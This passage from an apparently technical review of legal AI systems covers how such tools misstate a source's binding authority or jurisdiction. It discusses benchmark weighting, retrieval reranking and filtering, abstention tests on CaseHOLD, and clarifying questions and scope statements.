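The separate rates show that the second model never identifies a binding ruling. The last row shows that neither model has learned how authority changes with the forum. Scoring whole families makes shortcuts easier to detect, but a single bad label can fail an otherwise perfect family, so a benchmark should also report item scores.

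A benchmark can also give the two kinds of error different weights:

Average cost = (*a* × number overstated + *b* × number understated) / number of items

With *a* = 1 and *b* = 3, the prestige model has an average penalty of 0.25 and the other model 0.75. Swapping the weights reverses the result, so the choice of weights can decide which model looks better.

Overstating a ruling's authority in a brief can mislead a judge, but the opposing lawyer has a strong reason to point out the error. When a ruling's authority is understated, a judge may never see the error, because someone who is told that a favorable ruling doesn't count may give up. This suggests that tests should give understatement more weight for a tool used by the public than for one that drafts briefs. The Arizona dispute shows that understatement can do serious harm even when lawyers are involved, since no later order could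 undo a hearing that a defendant had already attended in shackles.

But overstatement can also cause someone to lose a right. A worker who believes that *Morris* binds California's state courts might sue in one, when only a federal court would have allowed the group claim. Taranukhin and Shwartz class advice about where to file as high risk for similar reasons. They recommend fixing the weights before testing and checking how much the results depend on them. Because the ranking can easily reverse, the two error rates should always appear next to any weighted score.

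### Is precedent a good model for a test?

Precedent doctrine is settled enough to supply labels, even though the judges in Arizona and on the Ninth Circuit misjudged a precedent's force. In both cases a higher court corrected them in plain terms, and such a correction is good evidence for a label. The dispute over three-judge courts is real, and the "unsettled" label covers it. Disagreement is the biggest problem for items about holdings, because competent lawyers can read the same opinion differently. Those items need several annotators and a record of their disagreements. The rules about naming the forum, dating the label and varying the issuing court are much less affected, because they mostly depend on facts that anyone can look up.

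Few countries have anything like the American mix of state courts, federal courts and equal circuits. In the English example used by Di Florio and colleagues, only the Supreme Court, the Court of Appeal and the High Court set binding precedent, and they form a single hierarchy. A model could therefore answer nearly every English item correctly by ranking these courts by prestige. It would mainly struggle with courts' own past decisions, which bind the Court of Appeal but not the Supreme Court. Items still need a forum and a date, but courts that aren't ranked against each other are much less useful in English tests. The unusual structure of American courts makes them well suited to separating authority from prestige, but passing a test built on them doesn't show that a model knows any other country's courts.

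Civil-law systems need different labels. Taranukhin and Shwartz suggest recording general properties, such as the type of source, the rank of the institution and binding force, and letting local experts define their values. Their list of civil-law sources includes code articles, constitutional decisions, scholarly commentary and settled lines of cases. The fixed-text method still works if the source changes from a code article to a ministry's guidance. Forums, dates and the "unsettled" label also carry over.

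The division between holding and dicta matters less in civil-law systems, and repetition matters more. In a test item about French law, a settled line of twenty decisions should count for more than a single decision. In an item about American law, twenty agreeing decisions from other circuits wouldn't bind a trial judge in California. A benchmark that applied either country's labels to the other would penalize correct answers.

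Science has no binding authority, so test items about binding force and court rank have no equivalent there. Part of the forum rule still applies to clinical guidelines, because an item has to name the patient's country. The fixed-text method can be adapted. A model's account of the strength of a trial result should stay about the same when the named journal changes from a famous one to an obscure one, but it should become much more cautious when the study changes from a large randomized trial to a report on three patients.

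The rule about reading applies to scientific papers with little change. A paper's main result and a speculation in its discussion section have the same authors, journal and date, so only a model that has read the paper can identify which one a sentence comes from. Scientific items also need dates and an "unsettled" label, although graders will often find it harder to agree on when a scientific question is settled than on whether a court has overruled a case.

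## What reduces these errors?

A legal AI tool can misstate a source's authority or jurisdictional reach because its search found the wrong document or because the model misused the right one. Most proposed remedies change the search, while others make the system ask a question or decline to answer. Several have improved answers overall, but hardly anyone has tested whether they reduce these errors.

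### Why similar wording is not enough

Search systems usually compare texts by word matching or semantic search. Word matching counts the words that a question and a passage share, and gives rare words more weight. Semantic search turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Both methods score only the text, so a sentence gets the same score whether the Ninth Circuit or a trial judge wrote it, and the score stays the same if the decision is later overruled. A place name affects the score, but only as one word among many.

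*Version- and Scope-Aware Question Answering over Normative Documents* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes how this affects a service that answers questions about Chinese government rules. Successive versions of a rule, or parallel rules from two cities, can have almost identical wording. Many documents share a generic title such as "Notice on ..." and differ only in date or issuing body.

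Ranking by similarity can also favor weaker sources. In *Navigating Global AI Regulation*, Ford, Rane and Leavy (2026) built a search system for AI rules in 68 jurisdictions and found that it often ranked reports about legislation above the legislation itself, probably because the reports use the same everyday language as the people asking.

De Martim argues that better embeddings can't close this gap. That is clearly right when two texts are identical, because comparing their wording can't tell them apart. The system needs separate records of who issued each document, where it applies and when it was in force.

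### Adding authority to the score

One way to use those records is to add points for rank and place to the similarity score. Sarker (2026), in *A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI*, proposes this formula:

Score = *w*ₛ × similarity + *w*ₐ × authority + *w*ⱼ × jurisdiction match + *w*_f × freshness + *w*ₚ × provenance − *w*_c × conflict

Provenance is how completely the record shows where a document came from. Conflict covers known adverse treatment of the document, such as a later ruling against it. The system's operator chooses the weights, *w*.

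Suppose a tenant in New York asks how long a landlord can keep a deposit. The search finds New York's statute, whose formal wording gives it a similarity of 0.50, and a blog post about California that repeats the question almost word for word and gets 0.95. The statute scores 1 for both authority and jurisdiction. The blog post scores 0.1 and 0. If the other three terms are equal, the winner depends on the weights:

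| Weights for similarity, authority and jurisdiction | New York statute | California blog post |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.40 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.60 | 0.76 + 0.01 + 0 = **0.77** |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.20 = **0.70** | 0.57 + 0.02 + 0 = 0.59 |

Raising the last two weights further can rank a barely relevant source above a relevant one. With weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, a New York statute on dog licenses with a similarity of 0.1 would score 0.82. A New York court's guide to deposits, with a similarity of 0.9 and an authority of 0.3, would score only 0.70. No single set of weights is likely to suit every question. Sarker's only tests used simulated decisions, so they don't show how the formula would affect real answers.

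Pang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Legal-R1*, built and tested a system with a simpler version of this idea. One of its agents plans searches of Chinese statutes and criminal judgments, and another ranks the judgments it finds. The ranking starts from a base score:

Base = *α* × relevance + (1 − *α*) × authority

The authority score is 1.1 for high people's courts, 1.05 for intermediate courts, and 1.0 for primary and other local courts. The paper calls these scores "a lightweight prior rather than a hard filter."

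How light they are depends on details that the paper leaves out. It gives no value for *α*, and it says that the formula uses "normalized" authority scores without explaining the normalization. If the three numbers enter the formula unchanged and *α* is 0.5, a local court's judgment with a relevance of 0.85 scores 0.925. A high court's judgment with a relevance of 0.70 scores 0.90 and loses. In general, the local judgment wins if its lead in relevance is greater than (1 − *α*)/*α* times the gap in authority:

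| *α* | Lead needed with scores of 1.0 to 1.1 | Lead needed if rescaled to run from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.025 | 0.25 |

The same three tiers could therefore have a small effect or, if relevance is also scored from 0 to 1, create an advantage that no local court could overcome. The scores are described as lightweight, which fits a small effect better.

The tiers also rarely matter, because 49,351 of the 53,277 judgments come from the lowest one. In about 86% of randomly chosen pairs, both judgments are from that tier, so authority can't separate them. Another term subtracts points from a judgment whose sentence is about as severe as one already selected. This usefully gives the reader a range of outcomes, but a high court's judgment can lose its place to a local one with a different sentence.

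Reranking by both authority and variety in sentencing raised the trained search agent's average score on two Chinese legal benchmarks from 59.55 to 60.28, but lowered the untrained base model's average from 55.91 to 54.67. Neither result isolates the effect of authority, and the benchmarks don't count scope errors.

Ford and colleagues' system measures the distance between a question and each passage, and ranks closer passages higher. It multiplies the distance by 0.6 for enacted legislation and by 0.8 for proposed legislation, and leaves it unchanged for other documents. A statute at a distance of 0.80 drops to 0.48 and ranks above a report at 0.50, but a statute at 0.90 drops only to 0.54 and ranks below the report. Ford and colleagues don't compare results with and without the multipliers.

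In this research, "authority" can also mean how often other cases cite a case. *Cross-Architecture LLM Ensembles, Feature-Based Reranking and Retrieval-Augmented Prompting for Legal Information Processing* (2026) uses these counts as "authority" features in a system for finding cited Canadian cases. The counts help predict the next citation, but they don't show whether a case is binding, since an overruled landmark may have thousands of citations and a binding decision from last week may have none.

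### Removing sources before ranking

The other main remedy is to exclude sources that don't apply and rank only what is left. Wang and colleagues chose this for their service, DeepKnown, because a strong enough match can outweigh any penalty but can't bring back a document that the system has removed. It works in these steps:

1. When a document arrives, a model extracts its issuer, dates and type, as well as the places and people it covers. Human reviewers check the results.
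2. The system links the document to any earlier version it replaces.
3. When a question arrives, the system removes documents that are no longer in force or that cover a different place, period or group. If it isn't confident in a document's record, it adjusts the ranking instead.
4. It ranks the remaining passages, and the model may answer only from those.
5. If too little is left, it relaxes the filters one at a time in a fixed order. If that fails too, it states what information is missing.

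Sarker recommends a similar filter for legal questions, but one that also requires a minimum type of source. If nothing passes, or the leading authorities conflict, the system should report that it lacks a sufficient basis for an answer.

Wang and colleagues compared DeepKnown with Google's Gemini File Search, a ready-made search service, on 200 questions and about 73,000 documents. DeepKnown scored 97.7 out of 100 and Google's service scored 88.1, a gap of 9.6 points (95% interval 5.7 to 13.8). This is the largest measured gain for any of these designs, but it comes from the company that sells DeepKnown. The two products also use different models, indexes and answer formats, so filtering may explain only part of the gap.

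Some of the gap has nothing to do with scope. Google's service returned nothing for six questions and gave no citation for two, and all eight scored zero under the rules. Full marks on those eight would have added 4 points to its average. Some of its other errors may involve scope, though the study didn't classify errors this way. For example, when asked for a prefecture's affordable-housing targets, it cited 35 documents and gave county-level figures instead of the city-wide ones.

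Filtering out repealed law can also help when a model has memorized an old version. Legal-R1's statute collection contains only laws in force. In one example, the system reproduced the current Article 14 of China's consumer protection law, while the same kind of model without search gave an older version that lacked the current clause on personal information. A collection like this would fail on a dispute that the old version still governs, as in the Thai social security case.

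### What a filter loses

When the metadata is wrong, a filter can remove the only correct source. Suppose a system checks four fields, gets each one right for 98% of documents, and removes a document if any field fails its check. If the errors are independent, it will wrongly remove about 8% of the documents it should keep. A weighted score would only rank those documents lower.

The system also has to recognize the jurisdictions named in a question. Ford and colleagues' system looks for these names before it searches. For one of 50 test questions, which was about the African Union and Asia, it failed to identify them and retrieved nothing. Similarly, according to *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, the word filters that narrowed STARA's search could miss state laws with unusual phrasing, which may explain some of the rules STARA failed to find.

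A filter can be too strict even with perfect metadata, because lawyers often want sources that don't bind the court. If the Tenth Circuit has never decided a securities question, a lawyer in Denver will want to read a Second Circuit decision on it. A filter that keeps only binding authority would hide that decision. Running a second search for persuasive authority and labeling the results would be safer.

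The filter also has to use the jurisdiction whose law governs the question, which may not be where the court sits. A federal court in New York deciding a question of Pennsylvania law, as in *Erie*, needs Pennsylvania's decisions, and a filter set to the court's location would remove them. Ford and colleagues handle one such case by adding EU rules when the system finds nothing for a member state, since EU law applies there too. The answer still needs to state that the rule is EU law and that national law may add to it.

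None of these papers compares weighting and filtering within one system. Filtering seems better for excluding repealed statutes and law from the wrong state when the records are reliable, because such a source shouldn't be used however well it matches. Weighting suits differences of degree, such as how much a persuasive decision should count. Neither ensures that the model uses a document correctly. In *CrossLex*, restricting the search to the correct jurisdiction's law barely improved the combined score for conclusions and citations, while fine-tuning helped more.

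### Showing the model what each source is

Some systems also tell the model how much weight each source has. *LawCompass* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese legal research assistant that searches about 220,000 statutory provisions and 100,000 court cases. It sorts the results by legal rank and keeps the original search order within each rank. When it has ranking information, its prompts tell the model to present and cite higher authorities first. Users can open each citation to see a record of the source, with details such as its court or place in the statutory hierarchy.

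Sorting this way prevents a well-matched blog post from coming before a statute. But it can also put a barely relevant statute before a case that answers the question, and it can't help if the search missed the right source. LawCompass also removes duplicates, which should limit the influence of repeated text. Schuster and colleagues reduced that influence by fine-tuning.

The paper tests relevance and user satisfaction but not scope errors. Two annotators with legal backgrounds judged the top five passages for each of 20 questions and found 79% relevant, compared with 76% when the system searched with only the user's original wording. In a user study, people without legal backgrounds, who are less able to check a source's rank, rated their trust in the evidence at 4.5 out of 5, while people with legal backgrounds rated theirs at 3.8. High trust is therefore a weak sign that the tool reports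 rank correctly.

Labels can also help within a single judgment, where a model might present a losing party's argument as the court's view. *Rhetorical-Role-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Sha, Sivanesan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about judgments of India's Supreme Court. A classifier labels each sentence by its role, such as fact, argument, precedent or the court's reasoning. The system groups neighboring sentences with the same label into passages. It then classifies the user's question and keeps only the passages whose roles suit that type of question.

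This could prevent the error in principle, but the design has gaps. For questions about the court's reasoning, the filter also admits the parties' arguments, so the model has to rely on the labels to tell the two apart. The system also merges any one-sentence group into the passage before it, so a single sentence of argument can be labeled as the court's reasoning. However, no question type admits passages labeled as a lower court's ruling, which should make it harder to report a reversed ruling as the outcome, though the system would struggle if a user asked what the lower court had decided.

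The researchers tested three models on 25 questions about each of 30 judgments. A judge model found that the retrieved text supported between 95% and 99% of the claims in the answers. The researchers did not compare these results with those of a system that ignored roles. The measure may also miss the error that matters here, because the text does support a claim taken from a lawyer's argument.

*A Study of Prior Case Retrieval* (Sha, Sivanesan and colleagues, 2026), a later study by some of the same researchers, used these roles to find the earlier cases that a judgment cites. About 23% of the nine cases that the full role-based system returned for each judgment were correct, compared with about 32% of the top ten from simple word matching on the whole text. Role labels may still help a model read a case, but this result is evidence against relying on them to find one. The study also shows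 why remedies need outside tests, since one of its ranking models scored 0.97 out of 1 on the team's own validation data and 0.14 on the official test.

### Declining to answer

If the search finds no suitable authority, the system should report that. Demir used CaseHOLD, a set of excerpts from US court opinions, to test whether models do this. Each excerpt cites a case, but a marker replaces the description of its holding. The model has to choose the right holding from five options.

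Demir added a sixth option, that none of the holdings is right. In 1,670 of the 5,314 items, he also replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, which made the sixth option correct. He gave the items to six generative models and four "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The table shows five of the ten:

| Model | Chose a holding when none was right | Abstained when one was right |
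|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 (decision model) | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 61.6% | 7.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.6% | 2.1% |

Jev was the most cautious model. Among the generative models, Gemini 3.8 Flash did best and GPT-4o-mini did worst. Most of the generative models were small, cheap versions run on low reasoning settings, so the strongest current models may do better.

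Compared with Gemini, Jev chose a holding in about 130 fewer of the items that had no right answer, but it abstained on about 800 more of the items that had one.

Combining two models was a better bargain. Demir accepted Gemini's answer only when a decision model called pplx-decider chose the same option, and sent the rest to a person. On the 3,720 items used for this test, wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4%. Needless reviews, where the right holding was available but the item still went to a person, rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. Demir compares such policies by their cost:

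Cost = *k* × wrong citations + needless reviews

Here, *k* is the number of needless reviews that are as bad as one wrong citation. If *k* is 1, Gemini alone is slightly better, with a weighted error of 21.4 compared with 22.1 for the pair. If *k* is 5, the weighted error is 95.0 for Gemini alone and 59.7 for the pair. The pair is better whenever *k* is above about 1.1, and a wrong citation in a court filing is surely worse than 1.1 needless reviews.

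This experiment tests for missing authority but not for misranked authority, so a model could choose the right holding every time and still present it as binding on a court that doesn't have to follow it. Demir acknowledges that the test doesn't cover overruled cases or cases from the wrong jurisdiction.

Checking whether two models agree may also be less useful for scope errors. It catches an error only if the second model doesn't make the same one, and Wang and Suresh found that all seven of their models tended to assume American rules when the question was in English. A version of Demir's test could measure how often models agree on a wrong answer by naming a forum, offering only real holdings from courts that don't bind it, and adding the option "none of these is binding."

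A system can also answer the part of a question it has evidence for, which is closer to what a user needs than a refusal. Wang and colleagues included 13 questions that their documents answered only partly. DeepKnown got full marks on 11 of them and Google's service on six, though the sample is small.

Some scoring methods penalize systems for disclosing gaps in their evidence. Ford and colleagues' system found details of Egypt's AI strategy but little about India's, and its answer made clear that it couldn't fully compare them. The automatic measure of relevance scored that answer zero. A developer who tuned a system to raise that score could end up with one that hides such gaps.

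### Asking where the user is

Many questions leave out the location because, as Wang and colleagues point out, the person asking doesn't know that it matters. Yao, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Intelligent Legal Assistant*, describe a system that first has the user select a location. The system then identifies what other facts are missing and asks about them with a list of options. It writes its analysis only when it has the information it needs.

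Asking users which jurisdiction they mean prevents the system from guessing, but every question takes time, and some users will give up before they get an answer. Asking everyone would also usually be unnecessary, since most of the real questions in *WildSEEK* didn't depend on local law. It is better to ask only when the answer depends on the jurisdiction. A system could check this by first looking up the rule in several likely jurisdictions. If the rule is the same in all of them, it doesn't need to ask.

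What the system asks also matters. A tenant who has moved from Los Angeles to New York and wants the deposit back on the Los Angeles apartment needs California's rule, so the system needs to ask where the apartment is, not where the tenant is now. Without legal help, many people can't answer harder questions, such as which court will hear their case.

It is still unclear how much clarifying questions reduce errors and how many users quit because of them. The *LawCompass* user study covered ease of use and trust but didn't compare versions with and without these questions. A useful trial would randomly assign people to one version or the other, then record how many finish and how many get the right rule for their case.

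With a scope statement, the system instead answers at once and says where the answer applies, as in "In California, the landlord has 21 days. Other states set different deadlines." This adds only one sentence, and a tenant in New York can see that the number may be wrong for them. A general warning that laws vary is much less useful because it doesn't reveal which state's rule the answer gives.

The accuracy of a scope statement depends on the system's information about the source. If a model has learned the 21-day rule without learning which state it applies to, it may leave the state out or name the wrong one, and an answer that names the wrong state could be more convincing than one that names none. Scope statements should therefore work best when the system copies the place, date and type of source from the document's record instead of relying on the model's memory. For a high-risk question,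 such as one about a deadline, the system can give the answer with its scope statement first and then ask where the apartment is.
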